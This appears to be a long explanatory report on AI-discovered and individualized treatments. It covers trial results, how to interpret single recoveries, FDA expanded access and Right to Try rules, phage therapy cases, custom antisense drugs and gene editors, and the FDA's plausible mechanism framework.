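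Results for individual drugs are mixed. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine discovered and designed with AI, was tested in a phase II trial on 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. IntuitionLabs reports that lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters over 12 weeks in patients on the drug and fell by 20 milliliters in those on placebo. Insilico has since registered a phase III trial. Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, also looked promising in phase II. Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but Recursion dropped the drug in 2025, which *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes to limited efficacy. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

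No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), though the agency is due to decide on one candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027. Baricitinib doesn't count because chemists had already developed it for arthritis. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". That description is fair for now, but most of the drugs AI has discovered or designed are still in trials, and the models that proposed them are several years old.

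### The case for trying anyway

Despite the failures above, the overall record of randomized trials does not support avoiding new treatments. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic et al., 2012) reviewed 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. The new treatment did better in slightly more than half of them, and on average it reduced the death rate by about 5%. Someone who joins such a trial therefore gives up very little, whichever treatment he gets.

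Those treatments had already passed laboratory tests and usually smaller trials, so the near-even odds don't apply to a drug whose only support is a high score. Those odds are closer to the best case for a well-prepared proposal.

Waiting can also kill people. Scientists developed AZT as a cancer drug in the 1960s but never brought it into use. During the AIDS crisis, an emergency screening program found that it blocked HIV. In 1986, investigators compared it with a placebo in 282 people with AIDS or severe symptoms of HIV infection. When they stopped the trial that September, 19 of the 137 people on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. Every month of delay before then had cost lives, but the evidence that AZT worked came from a placebo-controlled trial that took only about seven months.

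The stakes also differ between patients. If 100 people will all die within months without treatment, and a drug has a 7% chance of being a real treatment that would save 40% of them, the expected number of survivors is about three. That is a poor chance, but many people would take it if the drug didn't make their last months much worse or keep them out of a better trial. The drugs tested in CAST had seemed much more likely to work, but the patients had far more to lose from a mistake, since more than 96% of those on placebo survived.

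A single threshold for a "reasonable expectation of success" would therefore fit some patients badly. A doctor who prescribes a dying patient a treatment with a 7% chance of working may be acting sensibly, but she would mislead the patient if she said she expected it to work.

### What one recovery can show

A patient who recovers after taking an untested drug may have recovered for some other reason. Many diseases improve by themselves or come and go. Patients tend to try untested drugs when they are at their worst, and after an unusually bad spell the next measurement is likely to be better even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Doctors and journalists also report recoveries far more often than failures.

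Suppose a drug has a 7% chance of working, and that if it works, 40% of patients who take it will recover. If only 2% would recover without it, one recovery raises the chance that the drug works from 7% to about 60%. In a milder disease, where 30% recover without treatment and a working drug would raise that to 60%, one recovery raises the chance from 7% to only about 13%.

Now suppose that 40 doctors each tried the drug on one patient with the deadly disease, and we hear only that someone recovered. Even if the drug is useless, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 patients will recover. News of a recovery therefore raises the chance that the drug works to just 12%. The recovery is weaker evidence than before because 39 other patients also took the drug and we don't know what happened to them.

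The Castleman patient's case falls in between. He had relapsed five times, so he had improved five times, and a sixth improvement would not prove much by itself. The better evidence is that this remission was his longest. If the length of his remissions varied by chance, the sixth would be the longest one time in six. That is suggestive, and the laboratory findings about TNF strengthen the evidence, but the number of unreported failures is unknown. Joseph Coates's recovery is harder to interpret because he had several drugs at once and then a stem cell transplant.

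Sometimes, though, a handful of patients is enough to show that a treatment works. Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes wasted away and died. When doctors in Toronto gave a purified extract of insulin to 14-year-old Leonard Thompson, his blood sugar dropped within a day, and other dying children soon improved too. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou et al., 2007) suggests that bias is unlikely to explain an effect when treated patients do about ten times better than untreated ones. The evidence is also stronger if the change comes quickly after a long, steady decline.

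In a stable chronic illness, a doctor can test the drug further by stopping it to see whether the symptoms return, then starting it again. If the symptoms return without the drug and ease with it several times, that is very good evidence that it works for this patient, especially if she doesn't know when she is taking the drug and when a placebo. The Castleman patient's doctors could not safely run that test, because another relapse might have killed him.

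## How does compassionate use work for an unapproved treatment?

A US doctor can prescribe an arthritis drug for Castleman disease without asking anyone outside her hospital, but before she gives a patient a newly designed virus, she needs the consent of whoever makes it, permission from the FDA and, except in an emergency, the agreement of an IRB. Doctors usually get all three through expanded access, which many people call compassionate use, a term the FDA's regulations do not define.

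The FDA first wrote rules for giving unapproved drugs as treatment in 1987, according to the Federal Register (2009). Those rules covered individual patients only through an emergency provision, which set no criteria. The agency added criteria in 2009.

### A request for one patient

Suppose a man has an infection that antibiotics have failed to clear, and a company has an unapproved drug that might work. His doctor has to ask the company first, because the FDA cannot force it to supply the drug, according to the agency's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026). Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org for *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) that companies refuse far more often than the agency does.

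If the company agrees, it normally gives the doctor a letter that lets the FDA consult the safety and manufacturing data in the company's IND. She then completes Form FDA 3926, which the agency estimates takes about 45 minutes. She describes the man's illness, the treatments he has tried, the planned dose and the tests she will use to watch for harm. She also has to judge that the drug's probable risk to him is no greater than the risk from his disease.

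The FDA must then determine that:

- he has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists;
- the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable for someone with his disease;
- giving him the drug will not interfere with trials that could lead to its approval;
- he cannot get the drug in a trial or under another IND.

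A disease can be serious without being fatal. The regulation in the eCFR includes persistent or recurring illness that substantially affects daily life.

None of these criteria sets a minimum chance of success, so a dying patient could qualify for a treatment that is unlikely to work. The FDA may also reach a different conclusion from the doctor because it has seen confidential data about the drug, which it usually cannot share with her.

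Treatment can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the request, or sooner if the agency agrees. Lurie told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests.

The doctor also needs an IRB's approval. By default, a majority of the board's members must meet to review the request, but the doctor can tick a box on the form to ask for a waiver. The chair or another designated member can then agree alone. This saves time, but if the product is hard to understand, the ethics review depends heavily on one person's knowledge.

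In an emergency, the doctor can telephone the FDA and start treatment as soon as an official agrees. The FDA reserves this route for patients who need treatment within hours or before the next business day. The doctor must send the written request within 15 working days and notify the IRB within five working days of starting treatment. If a second patient at the same hospital needs the drug, the IRB should normally approve that use in advance, but if there is no time, the FDA does not intend to refuse an emergency request on those grounds.

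### How often the FDA agrees

The FDA received 2,288 single-patient INDs in fiscal year 2023, the latest year covered by its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, and allowed 2,261 (98.8%). Its biologics center reviews requests for phages, gene therapies, vaccines and blood products, and its drug center reviews requests for most other medicines.

| Single-patient INDs, fiscal 2023 | Received | Allowed | Share allowed |
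|---|---|---|---|
| Drug center, non-emergency | 1,326 | 1,318 | 99.4% |
| Drug center, emergency | 634 | 634 | 100% |
| Biologics center, non-emergency | 192 | 173 | 90.1% |
| Biologics center, emergency | 136 | 136 | 100% |

The overall rate therefore slightly overstates the chance that a request for a designed virus would be allowed. The biologics center allowed about nine in ten non-emergency requests in 2023, about 11 in 12 in 2020 and 2022, and all 125 in 2021. The figures do not show which products were involved. The total number of requests also varies a good deal, and reached 9,242 in fiscal 2020, mostly because of emergency requests to the biologics center in the first year of COVID-19.

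Companies probably refuse most weak requests before they reach the FDA, which would help explain the high approval rate. The FDA's review is still more than a formality. In an earlier random sample of 150 non-emergency requests, reviewers recommended changes to the dose, safety monitoring or consent form in 11%. When they stopped a request, common reasons included an incomplete application, an unsafe dose and evidence that the drug did not work for the disease.

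### Treatment under research rules

Expanded access fits awkwardly into the division between care and research. By definition, its primary purpose is to diagnose, monitor or treat the patient. But because the FDA counts it as a clinical investigation, the doctor becomes an "investigator" who must report harms, keep records and obtain consent under research rules. The agency says this word does not mean that she or her patient is in a trial. The consent form may state either that the treatment involves research, or that the drug is mainly for treatment but the FDA has not found it safe or effective for the disease.

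The IRB reviews the treatment under FDA rules written for studies, which require members to weigh the risks against the benefit to the patient and the importance of the knowledge expected from the treatment. Treating one patient rarely produces much general knowledge, so nearly all of the justification has to come from the benefit to that patient.

The sponsor, who is often the doctor, must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected harm the drug may have caused. The sponsor must also file a yearly report if treatment lasts that long, and when treatment ends, the sponsor or the company must send the FDA a written summary of the results. The rules do not require anyone to publish that summary, and the FDA generally cannot disclose the contents of an IND file. For example, the FDA should eventually get a summary for the patient who received Radical Numerics' phages, but other doctors may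 never see it.

Even the FDA can learn little from these reports, because the patients are often sicker than people in trials and take other drugs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a bad outcome. The agency knows of very few cases in which harms reported through expanded access contributed to the safety information on a drug's label, and of none in which they prevented approval. This should reassure companies that worry about a death damaging their drug's prospects, but it also means that more than 2,000 requests a year add very little to what doctors know.

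### Phages found for one patient at a time

The FDA has not approved any phage treatment, so American patients outside trials depend on expanded access. The best-known of these patients is Tom Patterson, a professor at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), who caught a drug-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii* infection in Egypt in 2015. By the following March he was in a coma. His wife, the epidemiologist Steffanie Strathdee, helped find researchers who had phages against the bacteria, and the FDA authorized the treatment as an emergency. Patterson woke within days of receiving the phages intravenously and eventually recovered.

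Patterson's recovery may not have been due to the phages alone. Saima Aslam, a UCSD physician, told the workshop recorded in the FDA's *Science and Regulation of Bacteriophage Therapy* (2021) that the phages suppressed his bacteria more strongly when combined with the antibiotic minocycline.

Strathdee and one of Patterson's doctors, Robert Schooley, set up a phage center, IPATH, at the university in 2018. Few requests to the center have led to treatment. According to Aslam, it received more than 1,000 in three years. Its doctors recommended a search for a matching phage in about 190 cases, researchers found one in about 77, and 28 people had received treatment by August 2021. Some patients had recovered in the meantime, and others had died waiting. UCSD itself treated 13 people. Aslam described seven of these treatments as successes, all in patients for whom several rounds of antibiotics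 had failed.

In 2024 Jean-Paul Pirnay and colleagues described a larger series, the first 100 cases from a Belgian-led consortium, with patients in 12 countries. They reported clinical improvement in 77% of infections and eradication of the target bacteria in 61%. Eradication was much less likely when patients did not also take antibiotics. The series had no comparison group, and the consortium had selected patients for whom it had a suitable phage.

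Randomized trials have been less encouraging. In a trial on infected burns, a standard silver cream did better than phages, although the phages had lost about 99.9% of their strength within two weeks of manufacture. In a placebo-controlled trial on urinary infections, antibiotics did slightly better than phages, but the difference could have been due to chance. Aslam thought that flushing the bladder had probably diluted the phages. That may be right, but people also look for explanations like this after a disappointing result.

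Early improvement can mislead too. *Bacteriophage and antibiotic combination therapy for recurrent Enterococcus faecium bacteremia* (Stellfox, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 57-year-old woman in Pittsburgh whose bloodstream infections had begun in 2013. CIDRAP News' *Case study highlights the potential—and challenges—of phage therapy* identifies her as Lynn Cole. In December 2020, bacteria had persisted in her blood for 26 days despite several antibiotics. Her doctors obtained an emergency IND and their IRB's approval, then added a phage, and her blood was clear within 24 hours.

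A case report written after the first month would have described a striking success, but the infection came back twice over the next few months. The doctors added a second phage, which doubled the total dose. Cole then went 147 days without a bloodstream infection and was well enough to travel. When the infection returned, she stopped the phages and moved to hospice care. She died of pneumonia seven and a half months later.

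The bacteria had not become resistant to the phages or the antibiotics, but Cole had developed antibodies against both phages. A blood sample taken 27 days after treatment with the second phage began reduced the phages' activity almost 100-fold, and later samples blocked it completely. Stellfox and colleagues suspect that the second phage or the higher dose triggered this response. They could investigate it because Cole's daughter and partner had kept collecting blood samples at home, which no expanded access rule required. But the antibodies may be only part of the explanation. Aslam described three patients who recovered even though their blood neutralized the phages, and one patient's blood did so before that course of treatment began.

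### What changes when someone designs the phage

Designing phages could help many of the patients for whom nobody can find one. IPATH's researchers found no phage in more than 110 of about 190 searches. But most of the patients for whom IPATH found a phage had not received it by August 2021, so designing phages would solve only part of the problem.

The maker's consent is a weaker check when a company has designed a phage for one patient. An ordinary drug company has reasons to refuse, such as a limited supply or a trial to protect. The company that designed the phage wants to provide it and may gain a good deal of publicity from being first, so any skepticism has to come from the doctor, the FDA and the IRB.

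A designed phage easily meets the requirement not to interfere with trials, since nobody can run an ordinary trial of a product made for one person. If many patients ask for similar products, the FDA may want a single IND that covers them all. The regulation does not specify whether two phages with differently shaped tail fibers are similar enough to share an IND.

The criterion about risk is the hardest to meet. The regulation requires enough pharmacology and toxicology data to conclude that the product is reasonably safe at the proposed dose, ordinarily the data the FDA would want before a trial of the same size. For one patient, that is not much data, but a designed phage may still lack it. Other scientists had already studied Cole's first phage, whereas a new design has no such history, and there may be no existing IND for the doctor to refer to. In that case, the FDA asks her to submit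 enough information to assure the product's quality, nearly all of which she would have to get from the company that designed it.

How much this matters depends on how far the design departs from nature. Radical Numerics changed only a phage's legs, and a laboratory can test which bacteria the new legs attach to. If an AI system writes a whole genome, as at the Arc Institute, a laboratory can search it for toxin genes or for genes that would let the virus lie dormant inside bacteria. These searches mostly compare the sequence with known genes, so they are less reliable when it resembles nothing in the databases.

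Some dangers of a treatment have little to do with its design. One of Aslam's patients, who had an implanted heart pump, developed fever, chills and shortness of breath within two hours of receiving a new phage preparation, and again after the next dose. His doctors stopped the treatment, then restarted it three days later with a very dilute dose and built up to a tenth of the original, which he tolerated well. Aslam suspected something else in the solution rather than the phage. Purity tests and a cautious first dose may therefore protect a patient more than knowing why the AI system chose a particular sequence.

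Doctors need to take particular care when using the emergency route for designed products. The Pittsburgh laboratory received the request about Cole in June 2020, and she took her first dose in December, by then in intensive care. Designing, making and testing a new phage also takes much longer than the few hours that define an emergency. A doctor could tell the IRB on the day the design work starts, even if the final request to the FDA is urgent.

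### Why Right to Try rarely helps

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients take unapproved drugs without permission from the FDA or an IRB. A patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed a phase I trial, not be approved for any use, and still be in active development.

Most AI proposals fail one of these conditions. A phage designed for one patient fails because nobody has run a phase I trial of it. Adalimumab fails because the FDA has already approved it, although doctors can prescribe it off-label. The act might cover an AI-designed molecule that had reached phase II, but the patient would still need the company's agreement, because the act does not oblige companies to supply their drugs.

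Companies have reported supplying few drugs under the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 by the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency does not publish the number of patients. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* cites a survey of 238 community oncologists in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told FactCheck.org that a company seeking FDA approval for a drug has little incentive to avoid the agency when it gives the drug to patients. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the act, now says it failed, though he credits it with pushing the FDA to simplify expanded access.

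The Right to Try Act produces even less information than expanded access. The FDA did not use outcomes from any of the reported drugs in deciding whether to approve them. The agency's proposed reporting rule would not require companies to look actively for serious harms, according to the Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

### State laws and Montana's treatment centers

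Some states have tried to fill the gap for products made for one person, starting with Arizona, which passed the first law on individualized treatments in 2022. These laws drop the requirement for a phase I trial but generally cover only treatments based on the patient's own genetic profile. The gene editor that doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, in 2025 would meet that condition, although the doctors used expanded access. A phage might not, because scientists design it around the genome of the patient's bacteria.

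A 2023 Montana law opened experimental treatments to people who are not terminally ill, and a 2025 law created a state license for experimental treatment centers. The centers must spend 2% of their annual profits on helping Montana residents get access to treatment. The products must still have completed phase I trials, so a newly designed phage would not qualify in Montana either.

A state can protect a doctor's license, but none of these laws overrides the federal requirement for an IND. A company that shipped an unapproved product to a Montana clinic for a patient without a life-threatening disease could not rely on the federal Right to Try Act, and the FDA could take action against it.

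### Europe, the UK and the WHO

European Union law lets member states run compassionate use programs for groups of patients, but only with drugs already in trials or under review for approval. For a single patient, doctors more often use national rules that let them order an unlicensed product on their own responsibility. A hospital exemption also allows hospitals to use gene, cell and tissue therapies made in the same country, on a non-routine basis, to a doctor's prescription for an individual patient. The national regulator must authorize the manufacturing.

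The exemption could suit a gene therapy for one child, but it fits phages poorly because they act on bacteria and not on the patient's own cells. Belgium instead treats phages as pharmacy preparations, so a pharmacist there can make up a phage medicine on prescription once an approved laboratory has certified the ingredients.

In the UK, doctors can prescribe unlicensed medicines called "specials" to patients whose needs no licensed product can meet. The manufacturer needs a license from the medicines regulator, which inspects its production, and the prescriber takes responsibility for using the product. No ethics committee has to approve the treatment, so one doctor would largely decide whether an AI-designed product is worth trying.

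The World Health Organization (WHO) developed its framework during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when doctors wanted to use drugs tested only in animals. It applies in emergencies when no proven treatment exists and a trial cannot start immediately. Scientific advisers must find support for the treatment in laboratory or animal studies, and both the national authorities and an ethics committee must approve its use. Doctors must then monitor the patients and promptly share the results with other doctors and scientists. US expanded access does not require this sharing. The framework is not binding, and the WHO intends it to lead to a trial, not replace one.

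## How can a treatment made for one person inform the next?

Expanded access usually helps one patient, and other doctors learn very little from it. They can learn more from individualized therapies, which are products designed for one patient or very few. Two patients may get therapies that are identical except for one small part, so much of what doctors learn from the first patient may also apply to the second.

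In treatments made for one person, caring for the patient and developing a drug overlap more than anywhere else in medicine. A team that designs a drug for a dying child wants to save that child, and it usually also wants to learn whether its method works so that it can treat others.

### Milasen

In 2018, doctors gave a girl named Mila a drug that scientists had designed for her alone. She had a form of Batten disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. A stray piece of DNA had inserted itself into one copy of a gene called *CLN7*, so her cells assembled the gene's RNA incorrectly. (RNA is the working copy of a gene, which cells read to make a protein.)

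The drug, milasen, was made for one person, but it relied heavily on data from other patients. It is an antisense oligonucleotide (ASO), a short synthetic strand that binds to a chosen stretch of RNA. According to *The powerful world of antisense oligonucleotides*, the scientists designed several strands and tested them in Mila's cells. They used the same chemistry as nusinersen, an approved ASO for spinal muscular atrophy. Her doctors then injected increasing doses into her spinal fluid, as doctors had done with infants on nusinersen.

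The FDA and an IRB agreed to the treatment beforehand, and Mila had no serious side effects in the first year. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Design of Antisense Oligonucleotides for Precision Medicine in Neuromuscular Disorders* reports that milasen gave her some relief and appeared to slow the onset of symptoms before she died. But with only one patient, it is hard to know how quickly she would have declined without the drug.

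Other scientists could not use milasen itself, but they followed the same process to make atipeksen for a patient with ataxia telangiectasia, another inherited disease. The same review reports that atipeksen made the patient's symptoms less severe. In 2021 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to test individualized ASOs.

### KJ Muldoon's gene editor

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 without a working version of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood. Ammonia forms when the body breaks down protein, and it can damage the brain. About half of babies with severe CPS1 deficiency die in early infancy even with intensive treatment, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. A liver transplant can cure the disease, but many children don't live long enough to get one.

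One faulty letter in KJ's *CPS1* gene made his cells stop building the enzyme partway through. His doctors in Philadelphia, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru, used a base editor, a molecular tool that changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny fat particles carried two kinds of RNA into his liver cells, one with instructions for making the editor and one, the guide RNA, that directed it to the faulty letter.

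The team designed and made the treatment within six months. The FDA cleared a single-patient IND under expanded access in about a week, and KJ had infusions at about seven and eight months of age. His ammonia levels then dropped, according to Scientific American's *Gene Editing Helped One Baby—Could It Help Thousands?*. He could eat more protein while taking less of the medicine that removes ammonia. *CRISPR Technology* reports that he also got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia.

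A baby who lacks this enzyme would not normally start to tolerate more protein on less medicine, so the editor probably worked, at least in part. But KJ still needed some medicine, and a few months of improvement could not show how long the benefit would last or whether the editor had caused harm that would appear years later.

### Two girls with the same side effect

The third drug, valeriasen, was also an ASO. Its makers designed it for Valeria, a girl with severe epilepsy caused by a mutation in the gene *KCNT1*. The mutation makes a potassium channel in her brain cells overactive, and the drug lowers the amount of *KCNT1* RNA. Scientists tested the drug in animals for eight to ten weeks, according to *Preparing for Patient-Customized N-of-1 Antisense Oligonucleotide Therapy to Treat Rare Diseases*, and doctors began giving Valeria rising doses in 2020.

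A second girl with the same mutation also received the drug. Both girls had far fewer seizures, but both developed a buildup of fluid in or around the brain. Valeria had severe hydrocephalus (excess fluid inside the brain) and died about a year after her treatment began. The other girl needed a shunt to drain the fluid and stopped taking the drug. The FDA later agreed that she could resume it at a lower dose.

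If doctors had treated only Valeria, they could easily have blamed her hydrocephalus on her epilepsy, since hydrocephalus and seizures can share an underlying cause. The second case made the drug a much more likely cause. Suppose that 5% of girls with this epilepsy would develop hydrocephalus within a year even without the drug. The chance of seeing it in a single treated girl by coincidence would be 1 in 20, but the chance of seeing it in both of two treated girls would be 1 in 400.

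No one could have predicted this from nusinersen's record. By 2022 about 11,000 people had taken nusinersen, and the FDA had received 16 reports of hydrocephalus since 2017. Doctors report such cases voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher, but clearly most patients did not develop the problem. The two drugs differ in chemistry and in how they act on RNA. ASOs that differ only in sequence can also differ greatly in toxicity, and the sequence is what scientists change for each new patient.

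Valeriasen does not show that individualized ASOs are generally too dangerous to use. In 2026, *Individualized antisense oligonucleotides for SCN2A-related developmental epileptic encephalopathy* described two boys, aged 9 and 14, who each received a different ASO for another genetic epilepsy. Neither had a serious side effect from the drug. Seizures fell by 90% in one boy, which is hard to explain by chance, and by 26% in the other, which might be partly normal variation.

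### The plausible mechanism framework

In November 2025, FDA officials proposed a way to approve products like KJ's in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Three months later the agency turned the idea into draft guidance, the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It applies when a disease is severe and so few people could use the product that a randomized trial is typically not feasible. A developer has to:

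- identify a specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease;
- design a product that acts on that cause or close to it;
- know how the disease progresses in untreated patients;
- confirm that the product reached and changed its target;
- show that patients improved.

The legal standard for approval, "substantial evidence of effectiveness", remains the same. The FDA expects that developers could meet it with one small, well-controlled trial and confirmatory evidence, which might come from the laboratory. Instead of using a comparison group, developers can compare patients' progress after treatment with their progress before it, or with records of untreated patients.

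The agency allows this flexibility mainly because larger trials are often impossible. Suppose half of babies with CPS1 deficiency die under current care and a gene editor would reduce that to one in five. A randomized trial would need about 80 babies to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only three or four babies a year are born with the disease in the United States, so the trial would take at least 20 years even if every family joined. Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also argued in the FDA announcement of the draft that children with very rare diseases cannot wait.

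A small trial can be convincing if doctors know what would have happened without treatment. If half of untreated babies die, the chance that 10 treated babies would all survive even if the treatment did nothing is about 1 in 1,000. But if better hospital care has reduced deaths to 20%, that chance is about 1 in 9. The developer's records of untreated patients therefore matter as much as the trial.

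Those patients' ages at treatment also matter. KJ was about seven months old at his first infusion, and many babies with his disease die before that age. If investigators compared treated babies with all affected newborns, the editor would look more effective than it was, because every treated baby had already survived the most dangerous months. Investigators would need to compare treated babies with untreated babies who had reached the same age.

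Confirming a treatment's effect on its target can also be difficult. Doctors may need a biopsy to check directly whether a gene editor has corrected liver cells, and a biopsy is risky for a sick baby. The FDA accepts that some effects in the brain are hard to measure and asks developers to use whatever methods are available.

Valeriasen would have largely met several of these conditions, since it acted on a known cause and both girls had fewer seizures. But the five conditions mostly concern whether a product works, and the FDA must judge its safety separately. The agency expects little safety data at the time of approval and will probably require developers to collect more afterwards. That is reasonable for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, but it means that some of the first people to use an approved product will have side effects that were not known when it was approved.

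The framework also makes it harder to say that a first patient is receiving only care. The FDA advises developers who want approval to plan their evidence as soon as they identify the patient and the genetic target, and to start recording the patient's symptoms while they are still making the product. The first human use may become the main trial. KJ's doctors used expanded access, whose primary purpose is treatment. A team that followed the FDA's advice would design the same infusions partly to support use in other patients, which looks much more like research.

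The FDA still listed the February guidance as a draft in June 2026. Even a final version would not bind the agency or developers.

### What carries over to the next patient

A base editor is easier to adapt than most drugs because its parts do separate jobs. The fat particles deliver the editor, the guide RNA determines where it acts, and the editor changes a letter there. To treat a child with a different mutation, scientists may need to change only the guide. Data on the particles, such as whether they inflame the liver, should still be useful, but data on where else in the genome the old guide might lead the editor will not be, because the new guide has a different sequence.

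The February draft follows this logic by allowing a developer whose editor the FDA has approved based on a trial to add a version for a mutation that nobody in the trial had. The developer would need laboratory evidence that the new version makes the intended edit, and would have to test for unintended edits elsewhere in the genome. The FDA might ask for more evidence, depending on the version.

A third draft, the FDA's *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), discusses when developers can reuse earlier data. Data that don't depend on the particular product, such as proof that a laboratory method is accurate, are easier to reuse than data on how strongly a product acts. A developer may also need another company's permission to rely on its unpublished results. The agency encourages data sharing in the February draft but does not require it.

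KJ's doctors planned to test this approach in an umbrella trial, which studies several related treatments under one plan. They intended to start in 2026 with children who have mutations in any of seven genes involved in processing ammonia. Each treatment would have almost all the same parts as KJ's, apart from the guide RNA. The FDA indicated it would accept some of KJ's safety data, and Musunuru expected to cut the time to make each treatment from six months to three or four. He hoped the agency would consider approval after the team had treated another five to 15 children, although they would need a company to sponsor the application.

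Fifteen children could provide good evidence that the shared parts work, but not that they are safe. If none of the 15 was seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as about 18%. The evidence on each guide would be much weaker, since some guides might be used in only one child.

In October 2026 the FDA issued more detailed proposals in *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*. Developers can study several versions of an editor under one IND, as RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* notes, and the new draft explains how those versions could also share one license. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a trade association's summary, describes the central idea as an "Individualized Feature Space", a set of limits on which parts of the product may vary. For example, the developer might specify in advance what changes it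 can make to the guide RNA.

A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change, not a new product. It might not need its own trial, but the developer would still have to test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. Widening the limits would require the FDA's approval, and a fundamental change could require a new license. The comment period closed on November 27.

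According to MichBio, the October draft covers different mutations in one gene if every version of the treatment aims for the same result. The trial that follows KJ's treatment covers seven genes, so its organizers might need several licenses even if that one trial provides all the evidence.

Making applications cheaper also won't cover the cost of the treatments. Companies helped make an earlier individualized product "at risk", without knowing whether they would recover their costs. The Scientist's *FDA Proposes Speedy Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* reports that one person involved could not tell from the February draft whether the FDA expected companies to keep doing this.

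### Would the framework lower standards for common diseases?

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who study research ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for very rare mutations. In their comment to the FDA, published as Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they argue that officials have described it much more broadly than the draft does. The 2025 article said the pathway would be "also available for common diseases" with unmet needs. Tracy Beth Høeg, as head of the FDA's drug center, later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare diseases. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe worry that extending it this way could inappropriately lower the FDA's standards. They also object that the agency first announced the policy in a journal, before opening a formal way for the public to comment.

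Their concern about common diseases is convincing, because the best reason for accepting a small trial is a shortage of patients, and thousands of people with a common disease could join a large one. A plausible account of how a treatment works would not make up for the missing trial. In CAST, drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths.

The officials may have meant something narrower. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *FDA Publishes Long Awaited Draft Guidance on Plausible Mechanism Framework*, reads the draft as covering rare genotypes within more common conditions. If a common disease has an inherited form that affects only a dozen families, a trial of a treatment for that form is as hard to run as one for CPS1 deficiency.

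However, a developer could make almost any genetic disease look rare by dividing its patients according to their exact mutations. Umbrella trials partly address this problem. If 200 people with different mutations can take versions of the same product in one trial, investigators may be able to randomize them, perhaps by having some start treatment six months later. That delay would be hard to justify for babies who might die in the meantime, but it could work well for a disease that progresses slowly. The draft already asks developers to explain why a randomized trial is not feasible, and the FDA could require that explanation to cover all the versions together.

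### Which AI-proposed treatments could qualify?

The framework does not depend on who designed the product, so an AI system's design could qualify on the same terms as a scientist's. The table compares three AI-proposed treatments on the first four conditions. It omits the fifth, improvement in patients, because that can be judged only after treatment.

| Proposal | Known cause? | Acts on the cause? | Predictable without treatment? | Can doctors confirm the effect? |
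|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editor for a proven mutation | Yes | Yes | Often, in severe childhood diseases | Sometimes |
| Phage for one resistant infection | Yes, the bacteria | Yes | Often not | Yes, by testing for the bacteria |
| Adalimumab for Castleman disease | No | Uncertain | No, it relapses unpredictably | Partly, from blood tests |

Gene editors are the best fit for applying what was learned from one patient's treatment to the next. An AI system might choose the guide RNA, predict where else in the genome it could lead the editor, or design an antisense oligonucleotide (ASO). The FDA encourages computer methods in early testing but still expects laboratory evidence for each version. If the system changed only the guide, the new version might fall within limits the agency had already accepted. A newly designed editor protein would be more likely to need its own license, because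 the old editor's safety data might not apply.

The AI system would also have to be right about the cause of the disease. The FDA wants evidence that the mutation contributes to the disease before treatment starts, and a program's prediction that a mutation is harmful may not be enough. If the prediction is wrong, the editor could make the intended change without helping the patient.

Radical Numerics' phages are a harder case. The bacteria are a clear cause, and the agency has left room for other tailored treatments that directly address the cause of a disease. But the February draft is mainly about genetic conditions. Infections can also improve for many reasons, especially when patients are taking antibiotics too, and investigators have already run randomized trials of phages.

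Adalimumab would probably fail the first condition, because the Castleman patient's disease is idiopathic, meaning that its cause is unknown. His doctors had laboratory evidence that TNF signaling was too high, which is better than a statistical match alone, but high TNF could be a result of the disease rather than its cause. Most drug matches based on patterns of association would have the same problem. A doctor can still prescribe such a drug off-label, but a developer would need a more conventional trial to get the new use approved. That trial would usually be easier to run than one for a custom gene editor, since every patient could take the same drug.

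## Who checks innovative treatment outside research, and who is liable for it?

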